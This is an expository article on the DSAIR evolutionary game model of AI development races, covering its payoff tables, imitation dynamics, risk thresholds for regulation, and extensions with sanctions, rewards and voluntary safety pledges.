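# The DSAIR model: an evolutionary game of safety and speed in an idealised AI race

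## How the model represents an AI race

DSAIR (domain supremacy through an AI race) is a mathematical model of developers who compete to be the first to dominate a field using AI, and who can move faster by skipping safety precautions. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts published it in 2020 in *To Regulate or Not*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They asked whether safe or unsafe conduct would spread among developers, whether the conduct that spreads is also best for developers as a group, and therefore when a regulator could improve matters. The answers depend on how long the race lasts and how risky unsafe work is.

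The authors built a model because they had no data on AI races. The effects of a new technology are also hard to foresee until it is well developed and widely used, a difficulty called the Collingridge dilemma. The authors do not insist that an AI race is under way. They appeal to the Thomas theorem, an idea from sociology, which implies that if enough people believe in a race, their belief can produce the consequences of one.

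Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented an earlier formal model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and disaster is more likely the less safety the winner chose. They solved for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) objected that this leaves out how teams adapt their strategies over time and how rewards or penalties could influence this.

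### One round of the race

In the basic version, two developers race each other over many rounds. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which means following the precautions and paying for them, or UNSAFE, which means skipping them and moving faster. Nine quantities determine the rest of the model. The table gives values from the paper for a race with a large prize that can be won soon.

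| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b | round benefit: the market income at stake in each round | 4 |
| c | cost of following precautions for one round | 1 |
| s | speed of an unsafe developer, where a safe one has speed 1 | 1.5 |
| p_fo | detection probability: the chance per round that unsafe work comes to light and earns nothing in that round | 0.5 |
| B | the prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
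| W | race length: the rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| p_r | setback probability: the chance that a developer who is always unsafe loses all its gains | 0.6 |
| Z | number of developers in the population | 100 |
| β | strength of selection: how closely imitation follows success | 0.1 |

W is a fixed number of rounds in *To regulate or not*, the 2019 preprint by Han, Pereira and colleagues, and an average in the journal version.

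The first four quantities determine what a developer earns in a single round. Two safe developers split the market and each pays for its precautions, so each earns b/2 − c, or 2 − 1 = 1.

When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, its payoff depends on whether the rival's shortcuts are discovered. If they stay hidden, the two divide the market in proportion to speed, and the safe developer gets b/(s + 1) = 1.6. If they are discovered, customers drop the rival's product and the safe developer gets the whole market, b = 4. Each case has probability one half here, so after subtracting the cost of 1, the safe developer's expected payoff is 0.8 + 2 − 1 = 1.8.

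The unsafe developer in that pairing pays no cost. It takes the larger share, sb/(s + 1) = 2.4, only if nobody catches it, so its expected payoff is (1 − p_fo) × 2.4 = 1.2.

When both developers are unsafe, each gets half the market if neither is caught, all of it if only its rival is caught, and nothing if it is caught itself. Weighted by probability, the average payoff is (1 − p_fo²)b/2, or 1.5.

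| Own action | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | 1.2 | 1.5 |

So at this level of detection, a developer does better by being unsafe against a safe rival and safe against an unsafe one. Without detection (p_fo = 0), the safe row becomes 1 and 0.6 and the unsafe row 2.4 and 2, so being unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Within a round, precautions lower a developer's payoff, and they bring the developer a benefit in return only if unsafe work risks exposure or a setback. The table does not include payoffs for users and bystanders, who might value safe products for their own sake.

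### The whole race

Over a full race, a developer follows one of three strategies. It can always play safe (AS), always play unsafe (AU), or be conditionally safe (CS), which means starting with SAFE and then copying its rival's move from the previous round. The model includes CS because a company that sees a competitor cutting corners may well do the same to avoid falling behind, and because such reciprocal strategies have a long record of sustaining cooperation in other repeated games.

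SS, SU, US and UU denote the four one-round payoffs, with the developer's own action first, so SU is what a safe developer earns against an unsafe one. The payoffs for the whole race are as follows.

| Strategy | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | B/2W + SS | SU | B/2W + SS |
| AU | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (s/W)US + (1 − s/W)UU] |
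| CS | B/2W + SS | (s/W)SU + (1 − s/W)UU | B/2W + SS |

Every entry in the table is an average per round. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each gets B/2W per round, or 50 in the example. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, about 67 instead of 100. Against a safe rival, it takes the whole prize, worth sB/W per round, or 150.

Averaging the prize over the rounds affects how safe and unsafe development compare. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, 5,000 each, so in total terms hurrying would add the risk of a setback without increasing the prize. Per round, however, the unsafe developers receive 75 each and the safe ones 50. The model therefore assumes that getting the prize sooner makes it worth proportionally more, as it would be if a developer could go straight on to another race of the same kind. This assumption is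 much harder to defend for a race that happens only once.

The factor (1 − p_r) accounts for the setback, which wipes out everything an unlucky AU developer has earned. Han and colleagues describe the risk as growing in proportion to the share of rounds a developer works unsafely, so AS faces none, AU faces the full p_r, and a developer who is safe half the time faces half of it. In the preprint's table, the entry for CS against AU fits badly with that rule. CS plays SAFE once and then works unsafely for the remaining 98 or 99 percent of the race. Its slow first round leaves it behind, so it never wins the prize, but the table also applies no setback to it. This makes almost no difference when the prize is huge, but it overstates CS's payoff in a long race, where most earnings come from round-by-round income.

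With the example values, AS earns 51 against itself and 1.8 against AU, while AU earns about 60.5 against AS and 30.6 against itself. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but two unsafe developers each earn much less than two safe ones.

### Imitation in place of calculation

In classical game theory, the next step would be to work out what two fully rational players should do. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review of the methods that DSAIR uses, call this assumption of rationality often unrealistic, since A must think about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. Evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in the 1970s to study animals, does without the assumption. Animals do not reason about strategy. An animal's payoff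 is its reproductive success, so strategies that do well become more common over generations.

The same mathematics also describes people copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" here can mean a change in beliefs and norms over time. In DSAIR, it means firms copying what works.

The copying goes like this. Each of the Z developers has a strategy and an average payoff from racing against the others. Now and then one developer compares itself with another, picked at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

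1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the other's payoff minus its own. This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics. If β is zero, developers ignore payoffs and copying is a coin toss. If β is very large, they always copy the better earner, however slight its lead. At the example value of 0.1, a gap of 10 produces imitation 73 percent of the time and a gap of 1 only 52 percent, so developers often copy somebody who is doing worse.

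Imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so the model adds mutation, in which a developer occasionally tries a strategy at random. Mutation is assumed to be rare, to make computation easier. A new strategy then either disappears or takes over the population before anyone tries another, so at most two strategies are present at once.

The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the population. When k developers have the new strategy, the Fermi rule implies that the chance of falling to k − 1 divided by the chance of rising to k + 1 is e^(−β × lead), where the lead is the new strategy's average payoff minus the old one's at that point. The fixation probability is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the running products of these ratios from k = 1 upwards. If the two strategies earn the same, every ratio is 1 and the result is 1/Z, or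 one in a hundred. In the example, a lone AU developer among 99 AS developers takes over with a probability of about 0.64, while a lone AS developer among 99 AU developers has practically no chance.

With three strategies, the population jumps between three uniform states: all AS, all AU and all CS. The fixation probabilities give the odds of each jump, and from them one can calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. A reported AU frequency of 90 percent means that the population is all AU 90 percent of the time, not that 90 percent of developers are unsafe at any given moment.

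For most purposes a shortcut is enough. Strategy X risk-dominates strategy Y if

payoff(X, X) + payoff(X, Y) > payoff(Y, X) + payoff(Y, Y),

that is, if X earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be playing either. In a large population this inequality says which of the two is likelier to take over from the other, at any strength of selection. For AS against AU the example gives 51 + 1.8 = 52.8 on one side and 60.5 + 30.6 = 91.1 on the other. Unsafe conduct spreads, although an all-safe population earns 51 per developer and an all-unsafe one earns 30.6.

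The DSAIR model leaves out foresight. Developers choose strategies based on what has worked so far. They cannot anticipate that their own shortcuts will provoke others to take shortcuts too, or hold back now in the hope of a later agreement. The CS strategy does react to a rival, but by a fixed rule. Real companies employ people to plan ahead, and it is not obvious whether their planning would make restraint easier to arrange or lead companies to cut corners sooner.

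Imitation also requires developers to see how others fared and then get another chance to race. This assumption suits a world of many modest contests, like the one that The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes, with "hundreds" of races towards different objectives, from digital marketing to military hardware. It is a poor fit for a single decisive race for general AI, because nothing is left to compete for once anyone can see which strategy won.

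### Four simplifications

In DSAIR, developers can gain speed only by cutting corners on safety, not through talent, money or computing power. The stated reason is that compliance and ethical approval take time and effort. This is true, but it shows only that precautions slow a developer down and leaves open how much other factors might speed one up. The omission probably matters, because Armstrong and colleagues found that danger falls as capability counts for more in winning, and that when capability counts for almost nothing, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. DSAIR's assumptions put it close to the second case, so it should be expected to overstate the incentive to work unsafely wherever the best-equipped team would win anyway.

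The developers also start equal, with the same costs, speeds and market. The authors essentially reply that a baseline has to come first. Their 2019 agenda had already listed differences in capacity among the questions to study, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) later looked at developers with unequal connections to one another.

In the model, safe work never causes a disaster, though careful engineers have accidents too. Adding a general risk, p_g, that applied to everyone regardless of conduct would multiply every entry in the whole-race table by (1 − p_g). Both sides of every comparison would shrink by the same factor, so no inequality would change direction. The only effect would be weaker imitation, because the gaps between entries would be smaller.

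This holds if p_r is the extra risk from skipping precautions, not the total risk of unsafe work. Suppose safe developers fail 20 percent of the time and unsafe ones 60 percent. Unsafe developers then survive half as often as safe ones (40 percent against 80), so p_r should be 0.5. Using 0.6 would make safety look better than it is. The argument also doesn't cover accidents that spill over from one developer to another. The preprint treats those in a separate extension, where the safe rival also loses part of its gains after a setback.

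Finally, the model assumes a single race with one prize at the end. The paper concedes that this fits general AI poorly, since getting there would mean solving several problems, each perhaps with its own race and timescale, and it leaves combining these races to future models. It also concedes that W might not be constant, because the race could lengthen if unsafe work came to light or the public lost trust in AI.

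Six years later, the field had not moved far from this starting point, according to Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review that Lenaerts also co-wrote. They criticise existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races and neglecting the users whose trust affects how fast AI advances. They point out that open and proprietary AI models already coexist, with different specialities and prices, and that laboratories can share safety benchmarks or even profits. They still think AI development is often winner-takes-most, so DSAIR's prize exaggerates something real, though the exaggeration is large. If developers divided the prize in proportion to speed, as they already divide the income from each round, a safe developer in the worked example would get 40 percent of it in a race against an unsafe one, instead of nothing.

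## When the model calls for regulation: race length, speed and risk

A regulator can improve on a DSAIR race only if imitation spreads conduct that gives developers a lower collective payoff than the alternative would. Checking this takes two comparisons. The first compares the payoffs of a pair of safe developers with those of a pair of unsafe ones to find which conduct is better for developers as a group. The second uses risk dominance to find whether always-safe (AS) or always-unsafe (AU) developers are more likely to take over a population of the other. Each comparison gives a threshold for p_r, the probability that an AU developer loses all its gains, and the two thresholds can be far apart.

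### Short races

When the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the round benefit b, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers get B/2W each. Two unsafe ones get s times as much if they escape a setback, or (1 − p_r)sB/2W on average. All-safe therefore beats all-unsafe when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For risk dominance, add up what a strategy earns against both kinds of rival. AS gets B/2W against itself and practically nothing against AU, which takes the prize. AU gets (1 − p_r)sB/W against AS and half of that against itself. So AS risk-dominates AU when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)3sB/2W, that is, when

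p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because AU wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, while AS wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

For s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe work gives the group the higher payoff and also spreads. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where safe work does both. In the dilemma zone between them, safe work gives the group the higher payoff but unsafe work spreads. A larger speed advantage for unsafe work raises both thresholds, to 0.67 and 0.89 at s = 3.

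The next table uses the example values from the previous section (B = 10,000, W = 100, p_fo = 0.5). Whatever p_r is, two safe developers earn 51 each per round, and a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 1.8.

| p_r | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Pays best | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.0 | 61.2 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.6 | 60.5 | 30.6 | safe | unsafe |
| 0.7 | 45.4 | 23.0 | safe | unsafe |
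| 0.9 | 15.1 | 7.7 | safe | safe |

The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma at a risk of 0.6 but not at 0.7. At 0.7, if two developers are both safe, either would lose by switching, as its payoff would fall from 51 to 45.4. A developer surrounded by unsafe rivals would also lose by turning safe, going from 23.0 to 1.8. All-safe and all-unsafe populations can therefore both sustain themselves, and the outcome depends on how hard each state is to leave. Unsafe work becomes more profitable once about a fifth of developers are doing it, so about four fifths of an all-unsafe population would have to turn safe before safety became more profitable. Chance copying is far more likely to produce the smaller shift, so unsafe conduct wins in the long run. At 0.9 safety has the advantage, becoming more profitable once about one developer in seven has adopted it.

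Within the dilemma zone, the level of risk determines how long a regulator would have to keep up the pressure. At p_r = 0.6, it would have to do so permanently, because every safe developer always has an incentive to switch to unsafe development. At p_r = 0.7, it could bring most developers over to safety and then only guard against a relapse. The threshold between the two cases is p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 in the example.

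Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar division in a model of two firms that plan ahead. When the risk of disaster is low relative to profits, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops too. In that case, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and stop too. DSAIR's developers only copy past success and can't reason this way, so the model is probably too pessimistic about the range between 0.67 and 0.78, at least for firms that can observe one another.

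The conditional strategy, CS, does almost nothing to protect safety in a short race, although similar strategies work in other repeated games. CS starts safe, so by the time it reacts it is already behind, and the unsafe rival still takes the prize. Its retaliation affects only the income from each round. In the example, it raises the rival's income slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5, because CS may now be the one caught cutting corners. This change is negligible next to a prize worth 150 per round. Han and colleagues get much the same results when they remove CS from the population.

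Enforcing safety would help developers in the dilemma zone, raising their average payoff from 30.6 to 51 at p_r = 0.6. In the compliance zone it would change little, though Han and colleagues allow that some encouragement might help if developers are slow to copy what works. In the innovation zone it would lower the average payoff, from 61.2 to 51 at p_r = 0.2.

### What the innovation zone rests on

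The loss in the innovation zone depends on counting payoffs per round. The paper's payoff table can also be used to compare totals over the whole race. Two safe developers each collect 5,000 from the prize and 1 in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 5,100. Two unsafe developers each collect 5,000 from the prize and 1.5 in each of about 67 rounds, which also comes to 5,100, but their total is multiplied by (1 − p_r), so any risk of a setback leaves them worse off than the safe pair.

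The equality is a coincidence of the example, but the general point holds. If outcomes were judged by total payoffs, all-unsafe would never beat all-safe in a short race, apart from a small effect of round income, and the innovation zone would vanish. If developers also compared totals when copying each other, safety would spread only above p_r = 2/3, at any speed, and the whole range from zero to two thirds would be a dilemma.

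Neither way of counting is quite right. A prize tends to be worth more when it comes sooner, but per-round accounting makes it worth 50 percent more to a developer that is 50 percent faster. If a round lasted a week, two unsafe developers would finish about 33 weeks early, and the prize would have to be worth 50 percent more than the same prize 33 weeks later. That might be true if an outsider were about to take it. For most prizes the increase seems far too large, and in those cases the threshold of 1 − 1/s overstates how much risk is worth taking for speed.

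### Long races

As W grows, the prize matters less relative to the income from each round. With the example values and p_r = 0.6, AS risk-dominates AU once a race lasts more than about 2,300 rounds. In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds at most 0.015 per round, so it no longer matters who wins.

Two safe developers then earn b/2 − c each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2. All-safe pays best when

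p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

The threshold no longer depends on speed, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly however fast they are. It depends instead on the detection probability, p_fo, and at p_fo = 0.5 it happens to be 0.33 again.

Unlike in the short race, however, AS risk-dominates AU at every p_r, even if shortcuts never cause a setback. Summed over the two kinds of rival, AS earns 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, while AU earns (1 − p_r)(1.2 + 1.5), which is at most 2.7. When p_r is below 0.33, the dilemma is reversed, and safe conduct spreads although developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. This is the basis for the paper's advice that in some long races a regulator should promote risk-taking.

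Detection is a simple form of regulation, so the model can show over-regulation, where detection leaves developers worse off. When the risk of a setback is p_r = 0.2 and there is no detection, unsafe conduct spreads and developers earn 1.6 each. If the probability of detection, p_fo, rises to 0.5, safe conduct tends to displace unsafe conduct and developers earn 1. Once p_fo passes about 0.71, two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones even without setbacks, so the dilemma disappears, but developers still earn only 1. Shutting a developer out of the market for the rest of the race once it is caught has the same effect as certain detection.

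Han and colleagues add that speed does not influence the zones in a long race. This is true of the threshold above but not quite of the AS threshold, because a faster developer still takes a larger share of the market from a safe rival. Without detection, AS risk-dominates AU only when p_r is above 0.64 for s = 1.5, and above 0.80 for s = 3.

CS does matter in long races, because it responds to shortcuts with shortcuts and so gives up its market share for only one round. Its threshold is 0.25 without detection and 0.17 at p_fo = 0.5, exactly half the threshold above which all-safe gives the highest payoff. But part of this advantage is an artefact of the payoff table, which applies the setback risk to AU but not to CS.

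If CS carried the same risk, it would risk-dominate AU exactly when SS > (1 − p_r)UU, in the notation of the payoff table. This is also the condition for all-safe to give the highest payoff, so a contest between CS and AU would pose no dilemma, and a regulator would have nothing to correct in either direction. The case for promoting risk-taking would then rest only on AS, the developers who keep paying for precautions while their rivals skip them.

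### More than two developers

With N developers in each race, the short-race threshold for all-safe to pay best stays at 1 − 1/s. The threshold for safety to spread rises to

1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The sum adds AU's winnings over every possible mix of rivals. Unsafe developers split the prize equally, so a lone one takes all of it, two get half each, and so on. Safe developers each get one Nth of the prize, but only if all N are safe. For two developers N·H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94 for five developers and 0.98 for ten. The compliance zone almost disappears because a single unsafe developer is enough to deprive the safe ones of the prize.

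Having more competitors also makes a race more dangerous in other recent models, through a different mechanism. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed. So the danger of adding competitors doesn't depend on DSAIR's all-or-nothing choice between SAFE and UNSAFE.

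The long-race result for N developers is less convincing. Adding developers widens the range of p_r over which all-unsafe gives the highest payoff, but largely because the market stays fixed at b while every safe developer pays the full cost c. With the example values, five developers would share an income of 4 and spend 5 on precautions. Han and colleagues raise b to 6 for their five-developer calculations, which leaves each safe developer with 0.2 per round. In a market this crowded, almost any saving looks good, so it seems odd to conclude that developers should cut safety in particular. The effect would be weaker if the market grew with the number of products or if a few firms left.

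### When others share the damage

So far a setback has hurt only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also try a version in which the setback makes a safe rival lose a fraction γ of its gains. In a short race this changes almost nothing, since a safe developer facing an unsafe one has only 1.8 to lose. Even with γ = 1, the threshold for safety to spread moves only from 0.768 to 0.774 in the example, when the calculation includes the round income.

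In a long race, shared damage makes unsafe conduct more common. Imitation depends on relative success, and an accident that also ruins the safe neighbour leaves safety with less of an advantage. With γ = 1, the threshold for CS rises to the one above which all-safe has the highest payoff, just as it would if CS bore a setback risk. Han and colleagues therefore find that sharing the risk improves social welfare in long races by allowing more beneficial innovation.

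The DSAIR paper concludes that its results are robust to shared risk, but it tests only a mild form, in which the chance of a disaster is p_r whether one developer in a pair is unsafe or both are. If each unsafe developer instead had its own independent chance p_r of causing a disaster, and either disaster wiped out both developers' gains, two unsafe developers would keep their gains with probability (1 − p_r)². In the short race, all-safe would then give the highest payoff above p_r = 0.18 instead of 0.33. This would shrink the innovation zone by nearly half, even without counting any harm to people outside the race.

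### Who counts in social welfare

The effects on people outside the race matter more to the case for regulation than any of these refinements. Han and colleagues say that AI development should benefit developers and "interested users in society", but their test compares only developers' payoffs. If an unsafe medical system injures patients, social welfare in the model falls only by what its maker loses. If customers avoid a product after learning it is unsafe, the model counts the lost sales but not the harm avoided. Leaving out these effects is a large part of why close monitoring looks wasteful in long races.

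If a setback does m times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the p_r above which all-safe is best for everyone together falls to the old threshold divided by (1 + m), in short and long races alike. With s = 1.5, it drops from 0.33 to 0.17 when the harm to outsiders equals the developer's loss, and to 0.03 when it is nine times as large. The threshold above which safety spreads doesn't change, because developers still copy whichever strategy gives developers the higher payoff. So in short races the dilemma zone widens by the full drop, and in long races the range where risk-taking should be encouraged shrinks.

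Outsiders can gain from speed too. An article in The Conversation by three of the DSAIR authors mentions better cancer diagnosis among the things heavy regulation might prevent, and patients who get it sooner are better off. Counting their gains would push the threshold back up. The balance must differ from one race to another, and it seems much more likely to favour speed for a diagnostic tool than for a weapon.

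Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a different kind of risk, in which an unsafe AGI may bring "doom" to every firm, whichever one caused it. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. DSAIR cannot represent a race that everyone would be better off without, because the worst an unsafe developer can do in that model is earn nothing.

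Even when only developers' payoffs count, a great deal of restraint can be best for them if they all share the danger. Gan (2026) models three laboratories that would all lose their stakes in a single catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his illustrative calibration, racing takes them through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Gan states that this rule is not a social optimum, because it leaves out consumers and losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. DSAIR's "social welfare" also counts only developers' payoffs, so "joint payoff" would have been a better name for it.

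### From thresholds to policy

In The Conversation, the model's developers argued that a single rule for every AI race would work badly. They recommended that regulators find out how long different races are likely to last, give priority to the "AI sprints", and worry less about the "AI marathons", where regulation could stifle innovation.

The paper is more guarded about short races. A short race needs regulation only if it falls in the dilemma zone, and with s = 1.5 the advice reverses between p_r = 0.3 and p_r = 0.4. No regulator could estimate the chance of a setback that precisely for a technology still in development. Per-round accounting and the omission of harm to outsiders each make the innovation zone look larger than it should. A regulator who follows the model is therefore more likely to regulate too little than too much, and has good reason to favour safety when unsure about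 a short race.

The advice on marathons is weaker. It assumes that developers stay safe while others profit from shortcuts, and that society loses nothing when they fail. The narrower point that risk alone is not enough to guide regulation still holds. The same p_r of 0.6 leads to unsafe conduct over 100 rounds and to safe conduct over a million, so rules based on risk should also depend on the timeline. The EU AI Act currently sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and none of its duties depends on how long a race is likely to last.

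## Sanctions, rewards, pledges and networks: the main extensions

A regulator who cannot measure p_r needs a policy that makes safe work spread in the dilemma zone but leaves the innovation zone alone. DSAIR's creators and their colleagues have looked for one by studying how developers can change each other's speed, promises made before a race, and who competes with whom. The work on speed and promises covers only short races, where safety pays best above p_r = 1 − 1/s but spreads only above 1 − 1/(3s).

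### Sanctions

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2021) lets developers slow down or speed up their rivals. A sanctioning developer, PS, always works safely. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, PS cuts the rival's speed from s to s − s_β, and its own from 1 to 1 − s_α. Such a sanction might mean reporting the rival to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate with it.

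Suppose first that both sides lose the same speed, so s_α = s_β. The unsafe developer stays ahead and still wins the prize, but later. It covers s steps in the first round and s − s_α in each round after that, so it finishes in

r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds, and the prize is worth B/r per round. Ignoring the small income from each round, PS risk-dominates AU when

B/2W > (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + B/r).

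The left side is what PS wins against another PS. The right side is what AU wins against another AU and against PS. This gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r). When W is large, W/r is close to s − s_α, and the condition becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α).

With s = 1.5, a loss of 0.75 on each side lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. As s_α approaches s, it falls to 0.33 and the dilemma zone disappears. (Han and colleagues write that a smaller r makes the condition easier to meet, but their payoffs imply the opposite, as does their advice to sanction as strongly as possible.)

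This sanction is inefficient, yet it works even at s_α = 1, where the safe developer gives up all its own progress. That is surprising, because in most models of cooperation punishment helps only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. Here the safe developer was going to lose the prize anyway, so it loses only some round income by slowing down.

However, this result depends on counting payoffs per round, because the sanction delays the prize without taking it away. If developers compared total winnings, AU would collect the same B from a race against PS as from one against AS. The threshold would then stay at 2/3 as long as the sanction slowed both developers equally and did not stop them completely.

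Sanctioning also tends to die out once it has succeeded. Without unsafe developers, PS and AS earn the same, so AS can replace PS by chance. AU can then invade, PS can displace AU, and the cycle starts again.

Over-regulation appears when a sanction is cheap and strong enough to change who wins. Take s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1. PS now moves at 0.7 and its unsafe rival at 0.5, so PS wins a prize worth about 70 per round. The threshold for PS to spread becomes

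1 − (3 − 2s_α)/s,

which is −0.6 in this example. Safe conduct therefore spreads at every level of risk. At p_r = 0.2, a population earning about 61 per developer gives way to one earning 51.

In this case developers adopt the sanction because it helps them win races, whether or not the rival's work is dangerous. Han and colleagues mention that companies might also slow their competitors for nefarious reasons, for example with cyber-attacks, but their model lets only safe developers impose sanctions. If unsafe developers could impose them too, sanctions that are easy to impose might do little for safety.

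### Rewards

A rewarding developer, RS, also works safely. It raises a safe rival's speed by s_β and gives up s_α of its own. Two rewarders each move at 1 + s_β − s_α, while against an unsafe rival RS does no better than AS. It risk-dominates AU when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

Unlike a sanction, a reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. With s = 1.5, a net gain of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.67, the same value as the sanction with equal losses of 0.75. Such a gain is plausible when the giver shares knowledge, which it also keeps, but less plausible when it lends staff.

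Rewarders stay rare because AS players accept their help and give nothing back. When an AS player races a rewarder, it moves at speed 1 + s_β while the rewarder moves at 1 − s_α, so the AS player takes the whole prize. If s_α and s_β are both 1, that prize is worth 200 per round, while two rewarders racing each other would get 50 each. AS therefore soon replaces RS. Rewarders are still useful in the dilemma zone, because they can displace AU where AS alone could not.

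In the innovation zone, AU then displaces AS, so rewards do not cause over-regulation, which Han and colleagues count as an advantage over sanctions. But their payoffs imply that efficient rewards change which conduct is best. In one of their examples, s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, so two rewarders move at speed 2.5 and each win 125 per round with no risk of a setback, while two unsafe developers win at most 75 each. An all-rewarding population would be better than an all-unsafe one at every p_r, and going back to unsafe work would be a loss. The zones do not show this because they compare only AS with AU.

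In the simulations, sanctions reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards, except when a reward lowered the giver's payoff but raised the recipient's by much more. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as it may be for new aircraft or medical products. Preferring rewards when the risk is unknown is reasonable only if needless caution does about as much harm as a preventable disaster. If accidents harm many people outside the race, sanctions look better.

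### Voluntary pledges

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers who have promised to be safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021; published in *Technology in Society* in 2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a pledge that two developers can sign before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. Each developer in the model follows one of five strategies.

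| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | yes | SAFE, but never punishes | UNSAFE |
| AS-out | no | – | SAFE |
| AU-in | yes | UNSAFE (cheats) | UNSAFE |
| AU-out | no | – | UNSAFE |
| PS | yes | SAFE, and punishes cheats | UNSAFE |

Under peer punishment, PS slows a cheat by s_β and itself by s_α, as before. Under institutional punishment, an outside body such as the EU or the United Nations slows the cheat. The model then no longer includes PS, because signers don't have to enforce the pledge themselves.

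Comparing PS with AU-out, the honest non-signer, shows why the pledge helps. When the two meet, no pledge applies, so both work unsafely and earn the same. Apart from the cost of signing, they differ only in what they earn against their own kind. Two PS developers honour their pledge and earn the safe payoff, while two AU-out developers earn the unsafe one. PS therefore risk-dominates AU-out exactly when the safe payoff is higher, which is when p_r > 1 − 1/s. Below that threshold AU-out risk-dominates PS, and nobody punishes it, so over-regulation does not occur. A signing cost that is small compared with the prize raises the threshold slightly.

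A rival's refusal to sign warns PS players before the race starts, whereas players using the conditional strategy CS learn of a rival's shortcuts too late. Matching a rival's behaviour is also fairly realistic, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) took their opponent's previous behaviour into account.

The simulations used 100 developers, with s = 1.5 and the usual prize. AU-out was the most common strategy at low risk, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risk. Without pledges, effective sanctions that put little burden on the sanctioner suppressed unsafe work in much of the innovation zone, while weak sanctions allowed it to persist in much of the dilemma zone.

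But pledges still need effective punishment, because signing also lets a cheat exploit a safe rival. With s_α = s_β = 1, PS stops while the cheat continues at a speed of 0.5 and wins the prize. The sanctions formula then gives a threshold of 0.6, so PS is vulnerable to cheats over the lower half of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues found cheats in the population when punishment was inefficient. With s_α = 0.3, PS overtakes the cheat, and cheating no longer gives an advantage.

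To stop a cheat from winning, an institution must also bring the cheat's speed below 1, so the penalty has to exceed s − 1. Han and colleagues tried penalties of 1 and 0.5 and found that the smaller one worked less well in the dilemma zone. When s = 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 slows a cheat only to the speed of a safe developer. The model leaves out the institution's costs and assumes that the institution always notices a broken pledge. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary legal contracts could enforce pledges, but a contract does not help much if the other party can hide its shortcuts.

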